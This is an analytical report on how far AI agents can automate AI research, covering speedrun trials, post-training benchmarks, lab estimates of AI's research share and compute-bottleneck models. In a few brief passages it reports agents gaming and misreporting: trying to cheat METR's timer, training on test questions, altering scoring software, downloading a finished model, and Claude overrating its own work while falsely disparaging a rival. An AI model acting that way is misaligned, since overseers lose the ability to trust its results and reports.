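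Whether the field is bottom-heavy or top-heavy depends on how people find better data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, noted that automated researchers could test many of the past changes by filtering the text in a new way, training a model and seeing whether it improves. If so, a large part of past progress came from improvements that agents could plausibly have reached. That is better evidence for a bottom-heavy field than the speedrun, though it still depends on judging old discoveries in hindsight.

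Some data work doesn't fit the apple-picking picture. AI companies spend billions of dollars on examples written by experts and on simulated websites and software in which models can practise. It's easy to think of asking a doctor to write medical examples, but producing them is expensive, so making ideas easier to find would save little. Selecting better text from the web also has a limit, because the supply is finite. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data would slow an explosion without stopping it.

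In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI concludes that data and scale are both important but doubts that either fully explains how fast efficiency has risen. The review's best guess is that efficiency has risen about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. Models also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

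The two explanations have different consequences for an intelligence explosion with fixed compute. If past gains came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale, estimates of the return to research are too high, because they credit researchers with progress that came from compute. If better data was responsible, agents might keep making progress on the same chips. Epoch AI adds that measured progress has been faster than many estimates of the return assume, which would raise those estimates. On balance, its author now thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely but doesn't rule it out. Forethought is less sure whether the evidence makes an explosion more or less likely, since dependence on scale also makes the past a poorer guide to what researchers will find with much more compute.

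### How lumpy is AI progress?

Progress is lumpy if it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias in 2018 that AI is no lumpier than other fields. Studies of innovation usually find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, with a few larger ones. Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI fits this pattern, because larger advances should attract more of them. In most disciplines, citations per paper follow nearly the same distribution after adjusting for the discipline's average. If AI progress were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers.

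Hanson was partly responding to Yudkowsky, who saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for large jumps. The program used none of what people had learned about Go and played better as a result. Hanson answered that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should barely change our view of the whole distribution, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he still held that very lumpy advances are rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise gives a low base rate for large technological discontinuities.

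The citation test is weaker than it looks because citations might follow a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely. If it were true, the most important paper of the year would attract a similar share of citations whether it improved efficiency by 10 percent or a hundredfold. The compute measurements are more direct, and they show one very large advance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 levels of compute, the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM.

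Even so, the figure of 352x is weaker evidence against Hanson's view than it might seem. Patel and Han point out that many changes to models mattered mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, by preventing failures in long training runs or fitting larger models into memory. These changes add little to efficiency in a small test, but without them nobody could have trained a Transformer at the scale where its advantage became so large. Much of the gain that the calculation attributes to one idea therefore also depended on many small ones.

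Hanson thinks lumpiness matters mainly because it affects who gets ahead. A team that found one very large improvement and kept it secret might leave its rivals far behind, while a stream of small improvements would tend to keep many teams close together. Scale-dependent ideas favour whoever has the most compute, even if every team knows them.

Lumpiness would also change how an intelligence explosion unfolds. If most of the remaining gains are small, agents that find many of them could improve fairly steadily, and early measurements would be a reasonable guide to later progress for a while. If most of the gains lie in a few large ideas, agents might stall until someone finds the next one and then improve quickly, like the agents just below the threshold in the top-heavy example. The next idea wouldn't have to be deep, since an agent with enough compute might well have found the Chinchilla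 correction.

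## Which improvements do AI agents find, and where do they stop?

An AI agent may stop making progress because few improvements are left, because the remaining ones are too hard for it, or because its setup limits it, for example with too small a budget or software that ties it to one idea. Only the second reason is evidence of a top-heavy field. If people go on improving the same code, there were still improvements to find. If the same model gets further with different software, its setup was limiting it. If a better model gets further under the same conditions, the weaker one probably lacked ability or speed.

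### From reproducing records to beating them

In 2025, AI agents had trouble reproducing improvements that people had already found. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested them on 19 tasks, each of which gave them the code behind one NanoGPT speedrun record and required them to reproduce the next. Even when a hint described the improvement, they couldn't reliably turn the description into working code, so a lack of ideas can't explain their difficulty.

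Agents have since found real improvements without hints. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best versions. It sped up a kernel used to train the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 percent. TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while the model works on a single problem, wrote kernels up to twice as fast as the previous best. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly trains a small language model for a few minutes at a time to see which changes help. In two days it found about 20 helpful changes, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11 percent.

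Most of these gains make an existing program somewhat faster without changing how it works. METR also warns that such reports favour successes and seldom show how much human effort the same gain would have taken. The reports show that agents can find some improvements, but they don't establish the limits of what agents can find.

### A recipe with little slack

METR designed its July 2026 trials to find that point. The trials started from the speedrun's 78th record, which followed almost two years of human work. Each of six models worked alone for up to five days, with 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 for model calls and computing. METR's software prompted the models to continue whenever they said they were finished. It also kept the timer and the final test in files that the models couldn't edit, because earlier agents had tried to cheat. Afterwards, METR did at least 40 re-runs of every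 solution that a model claimed as progress.

Opus 4.8 made the starting code about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster, roughly the gain from one or two human contributions. METR estimates that each 1 percent speedup takes $2,500 of human labour, which gives the two models expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The lowest horizon among the other models was $600.

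These horizons depend heavily on what one assumes about human costs:

| Human cost of a 1 percent speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The table also shows roughly when the agents ran out of improvements. Opus 4.8 matched people at $3,300, so it had gained about 1.3 percent by then, and the rest of its budget raised that to about 1.4 percent. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing after $2,300. The $14,400 horizon is more than METR spent on any run, so using it means assuming that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing further with more money.

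METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the ten main changes would be worth adopting. These were the largest:

| Model | Change | Estimated speedup | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | A shorter schedule that spends more of its steps on long texts | 0.6 to 0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | A shorter attention span in the last stage of training | 0.6% | Acceptable, less general |
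| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the model hits the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network when the loss is close to the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Loading the training data faster | 0.4% | Good |

The maintainer would have accepted seven of the ten changes but considered only three of them good. His or her favourite was the faster data loading, which GPT-5.5 found by looking at how long each training step took. Most of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and of little use for training other models. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants of the code, most of which just combined three settings in different ways.

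The acceptable changes account for about 60 percent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and half of the speedup from GPT-5.5. At $2,500 of human labour per 1 percent speedup, they were worth about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5, which is a poor return on a run that can cost $10,000.

The recipe still had room for improvement when the agents stopped. By July, other contributors had got further from the same record, and METR found no sign that the models knew about those contributors' work. METR also doubts that a less wasteful setup would have raised the final speedup by much, so wasted money was not the main obstacle. The most likely explanation is therefore that harder improvements were beyond the agents' ability. But the 78th record already included at least one improvement by an AI agent, so some of the easy ones had been found before these agents started. METR also found that agents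 became slightly more ambitious when they could run experiments in parallel, which suggests that the setup had some effect on what they tried.

### A contest with more room

Agents did much better in Prime Intellect's August 2026 study, which used the optimizer track of the speedrun. The study measured how much of the 690-step gap each model closed between the baseline of 3,290 training steps and the human record of 2,600. A model that needed 2,945 steps would have closed half of it. The agents had no internet access, and they knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

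| Model | Length of best run | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 41% | 81.7% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 36% | 53.6% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.6 days | 24% | 52.2% | 11% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0 days | 16% | 39.4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 19% | 35.9% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 days | 8% | 8.1% | 2% |

The final scores make the ranking look more precise than it is. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model in the same software typically differed by about 54 steps, which is 8 percent of the gap. Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5 after a day, and then ran for three times as long. The difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 after a day was 224 steps, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

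Newer models also didn't always do better. GLM 5.2 closed 20 percent of the gap, while its successor, GLM 5.3, set no record. The two ran in different software, so the difference may not be due to the models.

People had already reached 2,600 steps, so further improvements were still possible when each agent stopped. The weaker models had much the same ideas as the stronger ones, so they seem to have done worse mainly because of how they tested those ideas.

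The way the agents handled random variation supports this. Their instructions included a slightly high estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation for itself, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 of those 62, the agent also discovered that two runs with the same recipe and random seed still differ a little, because the chips don't repeat their calculations exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller gains for the same money.

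An agent that can't tell a 0.2 percent gain from noise can't find improvements that small, even when the change needed is simple. In METR's trials, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 mistook noise for progress.

### What agents gain from other people's ideas

GPT-5.5 took part in both of Prime Intellect's trials. In August it stopped at 3,234 steps. In the spring, when it could read other contributors' work, it got down to 2,950.

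The spring trial gives some idea of where the difference came from. GPT-5.5 first reached 3,296 steps, then 3,205 after reading the Claude agent's notes on its best ideas. In a later round, it started with both agents' earlier results and reached 3,037. It reached 2,950 in the last round, after human contributors had beaten both agents' results and published several new methods.

The two trials are hard to compare because the spring agents also had far more computing power. They shared about 14,000 chip-hours, whereas GPT-5.5's best run in August used roughly 200. People also intervened about 100 times in the spring, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or get them to drop an idea. Even so, GPT-5.5 improved each time it received new material, and it seldom looked for any on its own.

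The agents were also slow to see connections. NorMuon and MuonEq are variants of the Muon optimizer that differ mainly in that NorMuon rescales the update after Muon's central step, while MuonEq rescales it before. GPT-5.5 first tested MuonEq about 74 hours after it first tested NorMuon. A person who understood why one of them worked might have tried the other the same day.

In the first round, the agents dropped SOAP, an optimizer that takes account of how the gradients of different weights vary together. Prime Intellect cites this as an example of the agents abandoning promising ideas too early, often because they hadn't retuned basic settings such as the learning rate before judging a new method. By the last round, each agent's best recipe used SOAP. Someone who had stopped the trial after the first round might have concluded that the agents couldn't make it work.

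Claude also tended to declare the work finished. In the first round it was idle for about 22 hours, at one point because it had concluded that no options were left. It later cut another 170 steps with the help of newer human ideas. An agent's report that nothing is left to try is therefore poor evidence that it can't make further progress.

### New ideas or recombinations?

The changes that won in August recombined and adjusted known methods. They included better ways of rescaling updates, limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training.

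Recombining known methods took more than trying them one after another. Some agents built small simulations to study a method before testing it in a full training run. Kimi K3 did this with a step in Muon that evens out the strength of an update in different directions. The usual settings even it out only roughly, so Kimi K3 calculated new ones that did so almost perfectly. The idea was sensible and the mathematics was sound, so it took a real training run to show that the new settings made the result slightly worse.

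Prime Intellect can't tell whether the agents' lack of new methods is due to the contest or to a limit of the models. The contest doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because human contributors proposed new methods for the same track in the spring, while the agents made no progress in the round that required new ideas.

Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap without a fundamentally new method. If it had not learned the human contributors' methods in training, then originality accounted for at most 18 percent of the gap here, and an agent limited to known techniques could achieve most of what people had. But the models have different knowledge cutoffs, so the newer ones may have been trained on papers that the older ones were not.

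Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested originality more directly by asking agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of its gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

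People had already found the missing 85 percent, so the result suggests a lack of reach, though a test of one method is weak evidence about a whole field. Owen and Bye also chose a method that was good enough to publish, so their test samples the upper part of the tree. An agent could fail the test completely and still be able to find most of the field's improvements, if most are easier to find than this one.

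### Why the speedrun tests disagree

AI agents did much worse on a third speedrun test, NanoGPT-Bench, than in the August study. The AI company Intology released the test in May 2026. Agents had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100 chips and no internet access. According to Prime Intellect, they recovered less than 10 percent of the progress people had made in five months. Three months later, Fable 5 closed 82 percent of its gap, and METR's best agent gained 1.5 percent.

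Much of the disagreement comes from the units. METR reports how much faster the code became, while the other two tests measure results as a share of what people achieved. Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent of the gap in one test, which amounts to an 8 percent reduction in steps, and gained 1.5 percent in another. The difference between the two results is about fivefold in comparable terms, rather than the 26-fold difference between 39 and 1.5 percent.

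The starting points explain some of the remaining difference. METR's agents began with code that contestants had already improved 77 times, whereas the agents in the August study began with a tuned but fairly simple baseline, so they had many more easy improvements left to find.

The two contests are also scored differently. METR's agents had to reduce training time, so a change that saved 5 percent of the steps but made each step 5 percent slower gained them nothing. The optimizer track counts only steps, so an agent there can use elaborate methods such as SOAP without the extra calculation hurting its score. This lets it draw on a large part of the published work on optimizers.

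The best results in August came from newer models, from runs of up to nine days, and from the best of several attempts. Intology's agents had less than a third as much time as Fable 5, and nearly all the models in its test must have been older. In the August study, GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent of the gap in a run of about a day, which is close to Intology's figure. So the two tests may agree more closely than their headline results suggest, and the higher scores in August may be mostly due to three months of model improvements, longer runs, and repeated attempts.

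### How much depends on the software

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the model from those of the software around it better than the speedrun tests do. It tested Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in six kinds of research software. The agents started from a small language-model training program and pursued nine goals, such as using less training data or less memory, while keeping the trained model's quality above a fixed minimum. Each search allowed 100 experiments of up to ten minutes each on one chip.

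The comparison also included a conventional program that can only tune a fixed list of settings. Its results show how much of the agents' progress came from tuning.

| Goal | Starting program | Settings tuner | Best result with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |
| Training data (million tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 |
| Model size (million parameters) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 13.2 |
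| Peak memory in training (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.4 |

Even the worst of the six agent setups with Opus 5 beat the tuner on all four of these goals, so the agents were finding changes that tuning on that list could not have produced. For example, when they had to shrink the model, they reused the same layer several times in a row, with a separate learned adjustment for each pass, which was very similar to a recently published method. Chen and colleagues count 32 findings across the nine goals and note that many resemble current research, although some work by a different mechanism.

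These gains are much larger than METR's 1.5 percent. One reason is that the starting program came from Karpathy's autoresearch, which aims for low loss, so probably nobody had tried hard to make it small or memory-efficient. The minimum quality was also slightly below the starting program's, so agents could trade a little quality for efficiency. Chen and colleagues later gave the discoveries to a new search that aimed for quality. At the same model size, the result was about 2 percent better at predicting unseen text. Agents seem to make large gains on goals that people have neglected and modest gains on goals that people have pursued for years, as we'd expect if the easy improvements are found first.

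The choice of software made a large difference. With GPT-6 Astra, the best setup cut the training time to 240 seconds, while two others got no lower than 480. One of those two, Arbor, used fewer than 15 of its 100 experiments on average, so its result is a poor measure of what the model could do. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, came first with Opus 5 but did poorly with GPT-6 Astra. A simple method that keeps one program and tries one change at a time came second with both models, ahead of several much more elaborate systems.

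Agents can also get stuck while there are still improvements within their reach. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at very different scores, and that the differences persist even with much more compute. If every run had found all the improvements the agent could make, the runs should have leveled off at about the same score. Instead, each run seems to get stuck in one region of possible solutions.

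His remedy is to split the run into several copies from time to time. Each copy keeps the files but starts a new conversation, and after a while the run continues from the most successful copy. On 13 research and engineering tasks, this raised the average score by 66 percent over a single run with the same amount of computing. It also scored 44 percent higher than running the agent several times and keeping the best result, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more attempts. A long conversation full of earlier attempts may make it harder for an agent to think of something different.

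This weakens the case that METR's agents stopped because further improvements were beyond their ability. Opus 4.8 tested dozens of small adjustments after the last change it kept, so it seems to have been stuck in one region of the search space. Restarting might have helped it find more improvements. That probably wouldn't have raised the total gain from 1.5 percent to 15 percent, but METR's runs don't rule out that the same model could have achieved two or three times as much.

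### Research without a score to follow

All of these experiments gave the agent a number to improve. Much of AI research has no such number, or produces one only after months of work. Agents get weaker results in this kind of research, though their results have improved.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) covers both kinds of work. It found that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who took the same tests.

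AI models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a top score of 65 percent in the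 previous round, from October, so the best models may be improving quickly here too.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters when an agent has no outside score and has to decide for itself which of its attempts is best. If it can't recognise better work, a larger budget will give it more attempts but no good way to choose among them. The speedrun agents didn't have this problem, because they could see from each training run whether a change had worked. An agent that closes most of the gap in a speedrun could therefore still make very little progress on research questions that a ten-minute experiment can't settle.

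Relying on first attempts is a different weakness and may be easier to fix. METR's software prompted agents to continue when they tried to stop early, and a similar instruction might make a model revise a report. Any improvement would again depend on the model's judgement.

### AI's share of laboratory research

AI companies have started to publish estimates of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models.

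Claude's ratings of Anthropic's research may be too generous. In the spring speedrun trial, Prime Intellect noticed that Claude tended to overrate its own work and underrate the rival agent's. Claude once falsely claimed that the rival had never repeated its experiments to check them. If Claude is equally generous when it rates Anthropic's research, the true share is lower than 26 percent. The rise since February is harder to explain this way, unless the ratings became more generous over the same period.

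The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work, not its share of the improvements. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects because it handles many routine ones, while people make every discovery that depends on a new idea. Or it could lead a few projects that produce most of the gains. The estimate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it provides little evidence about the difficulty of the improvements Claude can find.

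METR's assessment of Anthropic, which looked at results instead of activity, found that the pace of progress had doubled. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might be about to cross this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks that it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

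Agents could help double a company's progress even though they found so little in METR's speedrun trials. Anthropic has newer models than those METR tested, and its researchers can point them at promising problems and discard bad results. A large company also has many programs that nobody has optimized 77 times. On those, agents may find gains more like the ones in *Auto-Research Arena*.

We can't tell from the public evidence how much each of these factors contributes. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Each generation of Claude may be finding harder improvements than the last. Or agents may be working through a large backlog of easy improvements that people never had time for, which could also double the pace until the backlog ran out.

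## Why might some parts of AI development be top-heavy and others bottom-heavy?

Easy improvements are probably more common in some parts of AI development than in others, and the cost of testing an idea may explain much of the difference. An agent can try thousands of versions of a program that runs in a second, but no company would pay for thousands of full-sized training runs. Cunningham and Shetty's trees are guesses that follow this reasoning, and the evidence for them is much better for some parts than for others.

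### Why expensive tests put ideas out of reach

Suppose one in 200 of an agent's ideas works, and one in five of an expert's. If each test costs $2, the agent will spend an average of $400 on tests before it finds an improvement. If each test costs $100,000, the agent's search will cost an average of $20 million and the expert's $500,000. The agent's success rate is the same in both cases, but only a very rich company could afford the $20 million search.

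Companies avoid most of this cost by testing ideas on smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of released models.

But small experiments can miss ideas that help only at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where AI ability is min(A, T)·T, with A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. An algorithm with an A of 10 does no better than one with an A of 1 when T is 1, but ten times as well when T is 10. An agent that could run only small experiments would discard the better algorithm. Real ideas are rarely so extreme, and there may be plenty that help at every scale. Researchers may have found mostly ideas that help at large scale because their companies kept buying more compute, which gave them little reason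 to look for others.

Better judgement would also make expensive tests less of an obstacle. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. If an agent's odds in the example improved from one in 200 to one in 20, its search would cost $2 million instead of $20 million.

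Agents can already make good use of small research budgets. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine-learning tasks for which agents get $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. The stronger agents reliably produced better models with more money. Nobody knows whether this would hold for budgets large enough for serious pre-training experiments.

### From chip code to pre-training

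The times in this table are rough.

| Part of the work | Example of an improvement | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Chip code | A faster program for multiplying matrices | Check the answer and time it, in seconds |
| Inference (running a finished model) | Serving more users on the same chips | Measure the speed and compare the outputs, in minutes |
| Agent software | A better prompt or tool | Run the agent on a set of tasks, in hours |
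| Post-training | A better way to turn a pre-trained model into a useful assistant | Train and score a small model, in hours |
| Data | A better filter for web text | Train small models on both versions, in hours or days |
| Pre-training | A new architecture or optimizer | Minutes on a tiny model, but weeks or months at full size |

Chip code takes the fewest resources to test, and agents have had some of their clearest successes with it. AlphaEvolve found a 23 percent speedup for an important kernel used to train Gemini, and a scheduling rule it found recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. TTT-Discover beat the best human solutions to the TriMul problem. The engineers who had set the problem told TTT-Discover's developers that its strategy was similar to the best human ones "but executed better".

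How much faster a program can get depends on how well optimized it already is. In another test that Cunningham and Shetty mention, an agent made a numerical program 142 times faster by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard library. A kernel that experts have already tuned can't be sped up by nearly as much.

Cunningham and colleagues expected agents to help a lot with inference too, since it is easy to verify whether a change works. But so far, OpenAI's agents have failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, while succeeding at 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Easy verification doesn't help much if an agent can't write a working program to verify. Still, an agent that fails at large pieces of inference code might find many small improvements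 to existing code, so these results don't show that inference is top-heavy.

Agent software is quick to test. In the eight-day run by Srikanth and colleagues, the agent proposed a rewrite about every two hours. Each new model probably also makes some easy improvements possible, because prompts and tools that suited the old model need adjusting.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests post-training by giving an agent a small pre-trained model, a skill to improve and ten hours on a single H100 chip. In March, the best agent, Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models scored 51.1 percent, so the agent closed about 36 percent of the gap. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol had closed 79 percent of the gap on one of the benchmark's four models, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). The two figures cover different sets of models, but that is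 unlikely to explain such a large change.

The developers and the agents each had an advantage in this comparison. The developers almost certainly used far more compute than an agent gets in ten hours, but the agents could train a separate model for each skill, while the developers needed one model that was good at everything.

A score that takes few resources to obtain can also be easy to cheat. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that some agents trained their models on the test questions, one altered the scoring software, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training its own. More capable agents were better at finding such tricks. Some of the many easy improvements that post-training appears to offer may therefore disappear under a stricter test.

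Agents in *PostTrainBench* also choose their own training data, so the results partly measure how well they choose it. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pre-training text gives only a one-time boost. They see more room for improvement in post-training data, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments for models, and AI systems could help design them.

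Pre-training produced the largest known gain, the Transformer, but agents' successes there have been on small models. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers see "signs of life". This fits the depiction of pre-training as top-heavy, but it may also reflect caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale them up, and a company might keep those decisions for people simply because a failed training run costs so much.

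### Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

If AI systems do most of the research, a company can add research labour much faster than it can add chips. How much this helps depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, adding labour while compute stays fixed can speed up research only up to a limit.

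Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model:

| What research needs besides labour | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 |

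Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that it can replace labour. But the biggest training runs grew even faster than compute got cheaper, so an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies kept shifting their spending towards these experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

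If the first estimate is right, an explosion with fixed compute requires only a return to research above 1, as in the Jones model with full automation. If the second is right, it requires improvements to get easier to find as algorithms get better. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

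Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two ratios may use different definitions of research, but they differ by a factor of 27. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

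Tom Davidson (2025) had replied to the same objection from Epoch AI a few months earlier in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a standard formula in which labour and compute matter equally at the start. The last column below follows his figures, and the other columns come from the same formula.

| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
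|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.5x | 6x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 316x | No limit |

Estimates for other industries mostly imply a limit between 2x and 100x. Davidson thinks a limit below 10x is implausible for AI research, because unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. He also notes that these estimates measure the effect of more workers, while AI workers would also become smarter and faster. As algorithms get more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

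Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models, which would cancel this last advantage. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against a σ close to zero, but it doesn't rule out a weaker bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and could have made up for the lost experiments.

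He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1 and that compute is therefore unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. Whether that holds depends on what counts as early. With ten times the labour, the last two rows of the table barely differ, but with 1,000 times the labour they differ threefold. Davidson gave only a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the bottleneck, a year of software progress could match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

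Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic problem in a comment on the post. The formula measures the limit relative to wherever research is now. If only one slow researcher worked on AI, with all of today's compute, the same formula with a σ of about 0.7 would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could go only a few times faster than that one person. Today's companies already go much faster than that person would, so either the formula is wrong or the choice of starting point matters a great deal.

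Anthropic was more pessimistic than Davidson in spring 2026. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that it would take only about a fivefold speedup of labour. In the formula, Anthropic's estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, and Redwood Research's to about 0.7 or a little more.

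The acceleration that METR later measured doesn't settle the dispute. Even with a σ of 0.5, less than six times the labour would produce the 1.7-fold speedup that METR's figures attribute to AI. A severe bottleneck can go unnoticed until the pace is close to the limit it imposes. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

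### When only one process improves

Davidson adds that there may be several routes to much better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. If full-scale experiments are too expensive, researchers can work on data or agent software instead. This works if the routes are alternatives, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where two processes are both necessary and AI improves only one.

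Let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiency of the two processes. Efficiency is the inverse of compute cost, so if the costs add up, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start at 1, each requires one unit of compute, for a total of two. The table shows what happens when A₁ stays at 1 and A₂ improves.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Gain from the start | Second process's share of the cost |
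|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33x | 33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60x | 20% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82x | 9% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2x | 0% |

Even unlimited progress on the second process only doubles overall efficiency, because the first process still costs one unit.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. AI improves the second process, which makes AI training more efficient and so produces better AI. The strength of this feedback depends on the second process's share of the cost. Suppose the feedback starts at 1.4, where any value above 1 makes work on that process accelerate. By the time A₂ has doubled, the share has fallen from a half to a third, and the feedback has fallen to 0.93. The acceleration therefore ends before overall efficiency has risen by a third.

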